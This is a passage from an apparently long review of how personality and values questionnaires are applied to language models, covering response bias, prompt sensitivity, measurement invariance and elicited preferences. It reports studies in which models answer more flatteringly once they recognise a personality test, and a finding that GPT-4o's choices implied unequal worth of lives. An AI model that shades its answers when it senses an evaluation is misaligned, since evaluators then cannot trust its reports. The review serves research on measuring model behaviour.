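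The researchers recorded the most probable of the permitted options as each model's answer. This always yields a rating, even from a model that would almost certainly have written something else. If a base model gives "4" a probability of 0.2% and "2" a probability of 0.1%, the method records a 4, just as it would for an assistant that gives "4" a probability of 99%. The scores of base and tuned models therefore look equally complete, although the base models' scores may rest on answers they would hardly ever give.

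### Evidence that base models have some profile

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* gives a reason to think that base models' ratings carry some information. The researchers gave Schwartz's 40-item values questionnaire to four matched pairs of base and tuned models. They averaged each model's most likely answers with the scale printed from high to low and from low to high, which removes some of the bias towards whichever option comes first.

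They then calculated how much of the variation in a model's item ratings could be explained by the value each item was meant to measure. The share averaged 42% for the base models and 61% after tuning, and it rose in all four pairs. If the ratings had nothing to do with the values, grouping 40 items under ten values would still explain 9/39 of the variation, or 23%, by chance. The base models were well above that on average, so their ratings did differ between values such as kindness, power and tradition.

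This is compatible with the poor reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues found. Their statistics measure whether a model's answers vary together when the described person changes, while the values analysis tests whether one model responds differently to different kinds of items. A base model could consistently rate loyalty above wealth and still ignore the description of the person in the prompt.

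The researchers then rewrote the items to make the value harder to spot. The item on devotion to friends, for example, became a description of someone who gets in the car when an old friend calls at midnight. For these versions, the share was 45% both before and after tuning. Tuning had made the models' answers more value-specific only where the wording made the value easy to recognise. The evidence for this difference is limited because there were only four pairs. The p-value was 0.0625, the chance of four coins all landing heads, so even complete agreement among the pairs couldn't have met the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also found no consistent effect of this kind on the Big Five Inventory, so tuning may not change trait scores in the same way.

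Ratings on prosocial scales rose from the base model to its instruction-tuned version in 11 of 12 comparisons, which agrees with Han and colleagues. The researchers then tested for the same change using the probability each model assigned to prewritten replies to real users' questions. Human raters had helped link each reply to particular values or traits. By this measure, prosocial scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five.

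Tuning also changed these probabilities. The researchers compared the shifts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the ten values, the shifts in reply probabilities were similar from one pair of models to another (0.78 on average), but within a pair they were almost unrelated to the shifts on the questionnaire (−0.10). So tuning seems to push different models in a common direction, but the questionnaire doesn't show what that direction is.

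### Diverse or only noisy

Base models could appear more diverse than tuned assistants for three reasons. Their scores could vary randomly from run to run. A base model could also answer as a different kind of person on each run, because it has learned from text by both anxious and calm people. This variation would reflect real differences among people, even though it would count as instability in a personality test. Finally, base models could have different average profiles because their developers chose different pretraining text. Only this last explanation would mean that the models differ from one another, which is the diversity that matters for convergence.

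Giving a base model a whole questionnaire in one document could help show whether it is simulating a population of different people or producing noise. When researchers send each item as a separate request, every answer may come from a new implied person. In a single document, the first few answers establish who is speaking, so someone who has agreed with "I worry about things" should go on to disagree with "I keep my cool". If the answers are consistent within each document but differ between documents, the model is simulating a population. If they are inconsistent even within a document, they are probably noise.

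Testing the third possibility requires comparing models' averages after subtracting the noise measured across repeated runs. Base models may well differ little, since developers draw on overlapping text and an average over many implied respondents tends to land near the middle. In that case, tuning would have moved the models from one shared profile to another. The older literature doesn't settle the matter. TRAIT, a test that Seungbeen Lee and colleagues wrote for language models in 2024, is often cited as evidence that model families have consistent but distinct personalities, which suggests that a model can become more consistent without becoming more like other models.

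### What a sound comparison would need

A sound comparison would give the base model and its tuned version the same prompt, in a form the base model can follow, such as a partly completed questionnaire. Since an assistant may answer differently when someone addresses it directly, researchers should also test the tuned model in its normal chat format and report both results. They should check how much probability falls on the permitted answers and reverse the order of the options, as the values study did. If a base model puts only 2% of its probability on the five ratings, its score deserves much less weight than one from a model that puts 95% there.

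The number of models matters more than the number of runs. With six base and six tuned models, one group's between-model variance would have to be about seven times the other's (2.7 times in standard deviation) for an F-test, which compares two variances, to distinguish them at the 5% level. With 30 models in each group, a variance ratio of about two would be enough. These figures treat the models as independent, but models from the same developer are not, so six pairs from four developers provide less information than the figures assume. The researchers would also have to report within-model and between-model variance separately for each group.

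Intermediate versions of a model would show when each change happened. The developer of the Olmo 3 models has released the base version along with versions from after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimisation. *Too Categorical to be Human* compares these stages in the 7-billion-parameter model, using two measures so that the base version is not penalised for failing to answer in a set format. It tracks emotion concepts rather than trait scores, but the same design would work with a personality questionnaire. Olmo 3 can only show the order of changes within one developer's training, so researchers would need the same sequence of versions from several companies to find out whether their assistants converge.

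## Audits of the questionnaires: how much of the profile is artifact

Some researchers doubt the personality scores of assistants for two reasons. Response bias can make assistants with the same trait score differently, and socially desirable responding can make assistants that behave differently score alike, because they all choose the answers that make the best impression. Correcting for response bias doesn't remove socially desirable responding, so each problem needs its own kind of test.

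### Separating a trait from a response bias

Reverse-keyed items make it possible to measure response bias. Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models, with each item in a fresh chat, and described every rating with one equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the rating, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the respondent's bias and ε is random noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A high trait level raises ratings on forward-keyed items and lowers them on reverse-keyed items, while a bias moves all ratings the same way.

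Over many items the noise largely cancels out, so a respondent's average rating is θ + b on the forward-keyed items and 6 − θ + b on the reverse-keyed items before flipping. The trait θ is therefore the midpoint plus half the difference between the forward and reverse averages, and the bias b is the mean of the two averages minus the midpoint. The table applies this to two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
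| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating, forward-keyed items | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Average rating, reverse-keyed items before flipping | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Trait | 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4 | 3 + (3.4 − 2.6)/2 = 3.4 |
| Bias | (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8 | (3.4 + 2.6)/2 − 3 = 0 |
| Score on a forward-only test | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Score on a reverse-only test | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Score on a half-and-half test | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The models have the same trait level, but their scores differ by 0.8 points on a forward-only test and by the same amount in the opposite direction on a reverse-only test. Their scores are equal only on the balanced test.

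The same reasoning applies to a whole group of models. If they differ only in bias, a model with high ratings on forward-keyed items also has high ratings on reverse-keyed items, as A does compared with B, so the two averages correlate positively across the group. The correlation is negative if models differ only in the trait, because a high average on one set then goes with a low average on the other. When both vary, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so its sign shows which is larger. With a correlation of ρ, the bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of their combined variance.

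For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among the models. Bias therefore accounts for 9% of the variation among people and 84% among models. Across all five traits, its share ranged from 9 to 16% for people and from 81 to 90% for models. The models' correlations stayed clearly positive after excluding five models that gave the same number to every item. Leaving out the negated items barely changed the result, so it can't be explained simply by models misreading negations.

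These percentages describe differences in the ratings, and flipping the reverse-keyed items removes most of the bias from a balanced scale. If p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the equation gives a trait score of θ + (1 − 2p)b. For neuroticism on the IPIP-NEO, 27 of 60 items are reverse-keyed, so p is 0.45 and only a tenth of the bias reaches the score, which reduces its variance to a hundredth. Because the variance of the bias is about five times that of the trait, bias would account for about 5% of the differences in neuroticism scores, compared with 84% on a forward-only test. The finding is a strong objection to surveys that used lopsided questionnaires, but a much weaker one to surveys that used balanced ones.

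Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 tests of risk-taking, including both questionnaires and choices between gambles. Across all 29 scales, items agreed less with one another the more evenly a scale mixed forward and reverse keying (r = −0.95, against −0.41 for people). Scales with few or no reverse-keyed items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, normally considered excellent, but agreement between items fell to about zero on balanced scales. They conclude that the apparent consistency came from bias rather than any trait.

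A low alpha is compatible with convergence, because alpha can only be high when the respondents differ from one another. If all 56 models were exactly equally agreeable, a balanced agreeableness scale would have an alpha near zero, as one would also expect if the models had no such trait.

The bias led some models to favour high ratings and others low ones. Meyer and colleagues consider this hard to explain by sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which should push every model towards agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar split on yes-or-no questions, with some models leaning strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". A bias without a common direction adds differences between models and can't produce a shared profile by itself.

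The evidence is thinnest for the assistants that most people use, because only ten of the 56 models were proprietary: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok. These models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to estimate the variance share reliably, and Meyer and colleagues treat the results for the proprietary models as descriptive. The figure of 81 to 90% comes mostly from open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so it shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude.

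### Why these models score near the midpoint

When Meyer and colleagues removed the bias, the models clustered near the midpoint on every trait. Surveys of finished assistants look very different. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, for example, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness over 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory, against 3.55 for people, and 2.11 for neuroticism, against 3.04.

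The choice of models is probably the main reason. Half of the open models had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and small models' answers often depend little on what an item says. A model that rates forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements alike gets a trait estimate near 3, however strong its bias. In the extreme case, five models gave every item the same number and got an estimate of exactly 3. Models whose answers don't depend on the items therefore all score near the middle, even if they have nothing else in common.

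The instructions may also have contributed. Meyer and colleagues told the models to act as a respondent and output only a valid answer, and their software prevented the open models from outputting anything else. The assistants in Shao and colleagues' survey could leave an item unanswered. Under Meyer and colleagues' stricter method, a model that would otherwise have declined has to choose a number, and the middle option is the closest to not answering.

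A third possibility is that asking items one at a time hides the profile. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five test in batches of different sizes, starting a new session for each batch. GPT-4's scores depended heavily on batch size.

| Trait | GPT-4, one item per prompt | GPT-4, 20 items per prompt |
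| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

GPT-4's profile resembled those of Meyer and colleagues' models when each prompt contained one item, and those of the assistants in the surveys when each contained 20. But newer assistants show a marked profile even when they see one item at a time. Shao and colleagues sent every item in a separate request, as did the *AI Psychometrics* Lab, a testing platform and not the journal article of that name. The lab's self-published report of April 2026 describes a shared profile of high conscientiousness and high agreeableness. Asking each item in a fresh chat may have flattened some models' scores, but it can't be the whole explanation.

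### Answers that make a good impression

Salecha and colleagues interpret the shift in GPT-4's scores as socially desirable responding, in which a model that sees several items recognises a personality test and answers more favourably. When they showed models five random items and asked where the items came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

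Salecha and colleagues then told GPT-4 that a single item belonged to a Big Five survey, and its scores shifted about as much as when it saw five items together. The label alone was enough to produce the shift, since GPT-4 had given no earlier answers. This is evidence against the explanation that scores shift because a model tries to be consistent with its previous answers.

They also checked whether the models had merely become more inclined to agree. In a version with only reverse-keyed items, more agreement would have made GPT-4 look less conscientious and less agreeable. Its scores still moved in the desirable direction, but by 0.37 points on average, compared with 0.82 on the normal test. Agreement could explain part of the original shift, but then the normal test, which mixes both kinds of item, should have shifted by an amount between the reverse-only and forward-only versions. It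 shifted slightly more than the forward-only version (0.76). The negated wording of the reversed items, which is harder for models to process, seems at least as likely a cause of the smaller shift.

Every model Salecha and colleagues tested moved towards the desirable end of the scale, and socially desirable responding can create a shared profile in this way. But going from one item to ten moved Llama 2 by only 0.18 human standard deviations, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 1.06 for GPT-4. Larger and more recent models generally moved further. The models' profiles could therefore become more alike in shape while their scores moved further apart. Differences between models would disappear only when most of them were near the top of the scale, where ratings can't rise much further.

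Direct questions may also hide differences in other ways. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes research in which models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them in response to indirect, contextual prompts.

These results do not establish which of GPT-4's two profiles is the real one. The model could answer a single item neutrally because it has little information about who is asking or why. When it recognises a personality test, it may be adjusting its answers for the test, or it may be answering in the character that its developers trained it to have. Salecha and colleagues showed that the scores depend on the setting, but one would have to look at the model's behaviour to decide between these explanations.

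### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Psychologists have long used forced-choice questions to counter faking. The respondent picks which of two statements describes them better, instead of rating each one. If both sound equally good, wanting to make a good impression gives them no reason to pick one over the other.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built a Big Five test of this kind. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate, from 1 to 9, how desirable each of 100 statements would be in an adult. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, the two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with those of people. They dropped two statements about voting, then used a computer search to pick 30 pairs of statements about different traits with nearly identical ratings. The ratings within a pair differed by 0.03 points on average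 and by 0.18 at most.

The respondent compares two statements on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". One pair sets "Respect others" (agreeableness) against "Remain calm under pressure" (low neuroticism), both rated 9.00. Another pairs two unattractive statements, "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself", rated 1.00 and 1.02.

Okada and colleagues invented 50 people with known positions on the five traits and described each in a few sentences. Nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered as each person under two instructions, one to answer as honestly as possible and the other to make a really good impression. They used two formats, rating all 60 statements individually from 1 to 7 and comparing them in the 30 pairs.

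The researchers measured faking by how much each invented person's score changed between the two instructions. For every model and trait, they calculated an effect size by dividing the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts. If conscientiousness rose by 0.6 on average and the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect size would be 1.2. They reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive value always means a more flattering answer.

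With individual ratings, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the flattering direction, but with matched pairs only four of the 45 shifts were significant. In the rating format, most models had an average effect size above 0.5, which the researchers advise avoiding. The average fell for every model in the paired format, typically to below 0.5, though some models still showed a noticeable shift. These effect sizes don't show how many points a score moved, because a small but very uniform shift can produce a large effect size.

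Matching the pairs also reduced accuracy somewhat. The researchers knew each invented person's true traits, so they could check how well the honest answers recovered them. Correlations with the true traits were often higher for individual ratings, though most correlations for pairs were still at least 0.50. Part of the difference comes from the design, which collected 60 answers per person in the rating format and 30 in the paired format.

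This is convincing evidence that assistants can fake a rating questionnaire when asked to, but not that they do so by default. Every model was playing an assigned person, and the flattering answers followed an explicit instruction. Okada and colleagues used invented people because their true traits were known, whereas an assistant's default character has no known true score. They suggest applying the same measure in more natural settings. For example, one could ask an assistant to take the test as itself, first with no special instruction, then with instructions to answer honestly, and then with instructions to make the best impression. If its ordinary answers were close to its best-impression answers and far from its honest ones, that would be good reason to doubt the default profile.

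But matched pairs would not replace ratings in a survey of assistants, because they would hide much of the shared profile even if it were genuine. In Okada and colleagues' scoring model, the answer to a pair depends on the difference between how well the two statements fit. Suppose an assistant is kind, diligent, curious, sociable and calm, all to the same degree. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" then fit it equally well, and if the two statements are equally good indicators of their traits, the model predicts no preference. The same holds for a pair of unflattering statements, so an assistant with a uniformly good character would answer much like one with an average character. Matched pairs can show that an assistant is more agreeable than it is calm, but they provide little information about whether it is high on every trait.

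Okada and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Xiaoyu Li and colleagues, in which forced-choice questions distinguished models better than ratings did and were less sensitive to temperature. If this also holds for current assistants, some of the similarity between assistants found in the surveys comes from the rating format.

### Whether a score means the same for an assistant as for a person

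Even an unbiased score may not be comparable with a human one. Psychologists require a test to have measurement invariance before they use it to compare two groups. Respondents with the same trait level should have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If equally sociable people from Boston and San Francisco tended to answer an item differently, a difference in scores between the cities wouldn't show a difference in sociability.

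In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 complete the Big Five Inventory-2 as 100 fictional people. In human samples, the items form five groups that match the five traits. None of the models reproduced this structure, whether they saw the items one by one or all in one conversation.

The researchers also measured how well the five-trait model fitted the answers, using an index that should reach at least 0.95. GPT-4 scored at most 0.58, GPT-3.5 0.36 and Llama 2 0.32. People scored only 0.71 on a related questionnaire, so missing the threshold doesn't discredit a model's answers on its own. People and GPT-4 differed most clearly when the researchers split each trait into three narrower ones, as the test's designers intended. The fit rose to 0.90 for people but fell for GPT-4. GPT-4's Cronbach's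 alpha was still 0.92, so a scale can look reliable even when the answers don't have the structure that its score assumes.

Sühr and colleagues also compared the models with more than a million people on an "agree bias", which is twice the bias b in Meyer and colleagues' equation. Halving it gives a b of 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the human average is close to zero. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people.

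The three models are old, and most of the analysis of their trait structure relies on answers they gave while playing different people. Without assigned characters, their answers hardly varied unless the researchers fixed the first answer in advance, and the five-trait structure did not appear in that setup either. The survey of 244 models, in which four of the five traits nearly merged, suggests that the problem is not limited to these three.

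### How much the wording of the prompt matters

Each score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with personality, such as whether the options are "1 to 5" or "A to E". Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured the effect of such choices in 13 small open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote five equivalent versions each of the instruction, the item, the option symbols and the description of the person the model should play. Combining these versions across five people gave 3,125 prompts for every item.

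They recorded the probability a model assigned to each of the five ratings and measured how far this distribution moved between prompts. The distance depends on both how much probability moves and how many steps it moves. For example, shifting 40% of the probability from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 gives a distance of 0.4.

Changing the instruction or the option symbols usually moved the answers more than paraphrasing the items did. Larger models responded more to their assigned persona, but even at 14 billion parameters, answers to many items depended more on wording changes that kept the meaning than on the persona. The Llama and Qwen models became steadier as they grew, while the Ministral and Gemma models became less steady. Some of the smallest models hardly reacted to any change, which the researchers attribute to a failure to process the content. Low within-model variance therefore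 does not always indicate a stable character.

An older study, *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), came to a more favourable conclusion. The researchers gave the Big Five Inventory to GPT-3.5 and three other models in 2,500 ways, combining five instructions, five wordings, ten languages, five sets of labels and two orders of the options. GPT-3.5's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across these settings, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people.

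Model size doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Huang and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was consistent too. The difference in what the two groups measured matters more. Huang and colleagues measured trait scores, each an average of 8 to 10 items, and showed the model 17 to 27 items at a time. Schwager and colleagues measured single items. If a change of prompt moves each item at random with a standard deviation of 0.7, the average of nine items moves with a standard deviation of only 0.7/√9, or about 0.23. Averaging helps less when a change moves all the items in the same direction, but flipping the reverse-keyed ratings then cancels part of the shift.

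Schwager and colleagues also note that their descriptions of the invented people may say too little about personality to make them differ much, which would make any effect of wording look large in comparison. They tested no frontier models and no human respondents, who also react to changes in wording.

### What remains of the shared profile

Response bias cannot explain the shared profile on a test with a reasonable mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The conscientiousness scale of the Big Five Inventory has nine items, four of them reverse-keyed. A model that answered 5 every time would score 3.2 (29/9), whereas GPT-5 scored 4.69. To score that high, it had to agree with the statements about diligence and reject most of those about carelessness. Rankings of assistants on tests with mostly forward-keyed items are much more doubtful, because a small difference in bias could reverse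 them.

Desirability is the more serious objection, and the scores allow a partial test of it. If assistants simply choose the flattering answer, their scores should be most extreme on the traits whose favourable and unfavourable ends differ most in desirability. Okada and colleagues publish the desirability rating of all 60 statements in their test. The table compares the gap for each trait, which is the average rating of the statements at the favourable end minus the average for those at the unfavourable end, with average scores from *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*.

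| Trait | Desirability gap (statements rated 1–9) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness | 6.6 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Neuroticism (low is favourable) | 6.4 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |
| Agreeableness | 6.2 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Extraversion | 4.5 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Openness | 4.0 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |

Four of the five traits fit the prediction. The models differ clearly from people on conscientiousness, neuroticism and agreeableness, where the desirability gap is large, and hardly at all on extraversion, where it is smaller because introversion is not especially embarrassing to admit. Openness doesn't fit, because it has the smallest gap but both models score about 0.7 points above people on it. Something other than general desirability probably contributes. Developers may want curious assistants, or the models' answers may describe a system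 that deals with every subject. The comparison is rough, because Okada and colleagues chose the statements to match across traits, which would tend to make the gaps more similar, and the scores come from a different questionnaire.

Assistants do choose the conscientious, agreeable and calm answers on the other three traits, but the audits undermine the usual interpretation of this pattern. Nobody has shown how much of it is impression management.

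Changes of prompt cast less doubt on the shared profile than on comparisons between assistants. GPT-5's scores differ from the human average by 0.6 to 1.1 points on four traits, while GPT-3.5's scores typically varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points across 2,500 settings. The gaps between assistants are often smaller than this variation, so many of them could come from prompt wording.

Sühr and colleagues' findings weaken the comparison with people most. Assistants do give higher ratings than people on items about diligence and kindness. But without measurement invariance, this doesn't mean that assistants are more diligent or kinder, or that two assistants that both score 4.5 have the same amount of the same trait.

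## Values tests: agreement in principle, differences in trade-offs

Values questionnaires avoid part of the problem with personality items. A chat assistant has no chores to do, but it does give advice, and that advice will favour some things over others. However, two assistants may both rate fairness and prosperity as important, then give opposite advice about a decision that serves one at the expense of the other. Most questionnaires measure only how far a respondent endorses each value.

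### Values that assistants endorse

Besides personality tests, Shao and colleagues gave their nine assistants five questionnaires on moral and social attitudes. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the assistants generally put fairness and avoiding harm above loyalty, authority and purity. They scored high on impartial beneficence, concern for everyone's welfare whoever they are, and low on instrumental harm, willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. Most also rejected statements that excuse wrongdoing, express enjoyment of cruelty or favour the dominance of some social groups over others.

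Kimi K2 was the main exception, with the highest scores for dominance and for opposition to equality between groups. The nine models varied more on these two dimensions than on any others in the survey, even though the average scores were low. The two Gemini models differed on opposition to equality, excuses for wrongdoing and instrumental harm, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on authority and purity.

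The evidence that assistants rank fairness above loyalty is weaker than the evidence that they reject cruelty. Assistants gave no valid answer to 27% of the loyalty items and 22% of the purity items. When the researchers reworded the instructions, scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire changed more than those on any other test, while scores on the dominance and sadism scales stayed fairly stable. On average, the assistants rated loyalty, authority and purity higher in Chinese than in English, and fairness lower.

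In a much larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on Schwartz's ten value types. They sent each model 150,000 queries and converted the answers of both models and people into scores on the ten values. They then measured the distance between each model and each country, counting differences in both the average scores and their spread. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart. Most models were further than that from even the most similar country, and about 92% of the squared distance came from the difference in averages.

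The researchers conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow core of values outside the range of any human population. Their figures for individual assistants support the claim that these values fall outside the human range better than the claim that the models converge.

| Assistant | Distance from the human average | Three leading values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence |
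| GPT-5 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |
| Kimi K2 | 0.945 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 | Stimulation, self-direction, achievement |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | Stimulation, achievement, conformity |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | Universalism, stimulation, self-direction |

(Universalism is concern for all people and for nature, benevolence is care for those close to one, and stimulation is the wish for novelty and excitement.)

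Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 are 1.505 and 0.536 from the same point, so they must be at least 0.969 apart. That is nearly twice the average distance between people, which the paper gives as 0.527. The models seem tightly clustered partly because the paper's two-dimensional map was made with a method that keeps similar points together but distorts longer distances. OpenAI's six models do look alike, since stimulation leads for all of them and their distances from the same point range only from 0.95 to 1.14.

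The paper's leading values need careful interpretation. Its text describes the largest group of people as high in stimulation and self-direction, but its table lists power, universalism and conformity as that group's leading values. It is also unclear what "leading" means for the models.

### Base models and values

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also compared three base models (Bloom 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) with their instruction-tuned versions. In every pair, tuning reduced the variance of the model's answers and shifted their average. Han and colleagues also found a fall in within-model variance for personality traits. The direction of the shift varied by model family. For example, tuning moved Qwen models almost straight towards the human average, but moved early Llama models in a very different direction.

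If tuning pushed every model towards the same values, the directions of change should match. They matched better in the four-pair study described earlier, which measured how likely the models were to give particular replies rather than their survey answers. With so few pairs and different measures, neither result is strong evidence about tuning in general.

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) compared matched base and tuned versions of 13 families of open models. They found no significant difference on any of five outcomes after correcting for the number of tests (the smallest corrected p-value was 0.078). This is weak evidence that tuning does not change values, because they accepted only answers in a strict format, which base models often failed to produce.

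### From rating to choosing

*STONIC* mainly tested whether a model's ratings predict its choices, using 5,144 situations that included everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the deployment of AI. Each model first rated the possible responses to a situation one at a time, then chose between pairs of them, with each pair shown in both orders, and finally wrote its own response. The study covered 35 setups of open models, 20 of them instruction-tuned.

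Only 17 setups produced enough usable ratings and choices. In the median setup, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, against 50% for chance. Ten of the 17, all instruction-tuned, passed every check, including one that the effect held in at least three of the four collections of situations. Pairs with equal ratings count as half a success, so some of the shortfall from 100% comes from ties. When a model gives two responses the same high rating, it endorses both, and the ratings don't show which it would choose.

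The order of the values also depended on the task. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free responses. Power came last in both the choices and the free responses. These open models seem to agree more on what matters least than on what matters most.

The median rank correlation between a model's value order in ratings and in choices was 0.73, compared with 0.43 between ratings and free responses. The second figure is less reliable because other models had to infer the values from text, and the main scoring method detected no value in almost half of the free responses. Changing the order of the options affected choices in all 18 setups with enough data to test it. A survey that shows each pair only once may therefore measure a preference for the first or second position.

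### Preferences inferred from many choices

A large number of choices between pairs can reveal a ranking without any rating scale. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer, in both orders, and repeated this for many pairs. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has a utility, a number for how much it is worth, that varies randomly around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

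P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. If the average utilities differ by 0.3 and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses x 58% of the time. If both standard deviations are 0.1, it chooses x 98% of the time. A small difference in value can therefore produce almost the same choice every time, provided that the choices contain little noise.

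The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models. Larger models also had more consistent preferences, with cycles (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) in under 1% of sampled triples. Their utilities were more alike, too. Mazeika and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the utilities of every pair of models and found that it rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They call this utility convergence.

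Noise may account for part of the measured increase in similarity with scale. Smaller models gave less consistent choices, so their utilities would look less alike even if their underlying preferences were just as similar. For example, if the true utilities of two models correlate at 0.8, the measured correlation falls to 0.4 when half of the variance in each model's measured utilities is noise, but only to 0.76 when 5% is noise. Noise is not a reason to doubt that the largest models resemble one another, because it would make them look less similar than they are.

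Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models become more alike because they learned from overlapping pretraining data. The trend fits that explanation, but comparing finished models by size can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. The researchers also retrained a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizen assembly, which reduced its political bias, so further training can change a model's utilities.

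The researchers used the same method to study political orientation. The models chose between 150 proposals for American policy, and Llama 3.3 70B imitated more than 30 politicians and party averages to supply their choices. The researchers then mapped all these choices along the directions in which they differed most. The models lay close together, which the researchers link to earlier reports of left-leaning outputs. They look close partly because politicians from opposing parties stretch the map along its main axis, and a language model imitating politicians may exaggerate their differences. The same models might look more varied among ordinary voters.

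### How stable these preferences are

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94% of held-out choices. Each model's choices were therefore consistent, although the paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. The 94% figure doesn't measure how similar the seven models' rankings were to one another.

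Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether models' preferences stay the same when the task changes. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made over 1.2 million choices, some in answer to a direct question and others while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

For 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*, the order of broad categories stayed much the same in every context. Rankings within the more subjective categories changed a lot, as did exchange rates, which measure how many units of one good a model treats as equal to one unit of another. The median change in exchange rates between contexts was a factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reported one such rate for GPT-4o, whose choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

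Exchange rates are fragile because they depend exponentially on differences in utility. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of N units of a good as a·ln(N) + b. When two goods have the same a, one unit of the first is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) units of the second. If a is 0.2, raising b₁ by only 0.18 multiplies the exchange rate by e^0.9, or about 2.5, but might not change the outcome's place in the ranking. Exchange rates are therefore a poor basis for comparing assistants unless researchers have measured them in several contexts.

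In a second experiment, the five models judged pairs of countries on qualities such as culture, coolness and life expectancy. For each model and quality, the researchers compared the model's choices between every two contexts and found significant differences in 37% of the 300 comparisons. The share was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (33 of 60) and lowest for Llama 3.1 8B (15 of 60).

The models also reacted to context in similar ways. Relative to its own average, each leaned towards richer countries when it was asked the question without context and towards poorer ones when it wrote the video script. Tests that provide no context would therefore measure all five at the same end of their range.

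### Requests that force a trade-off

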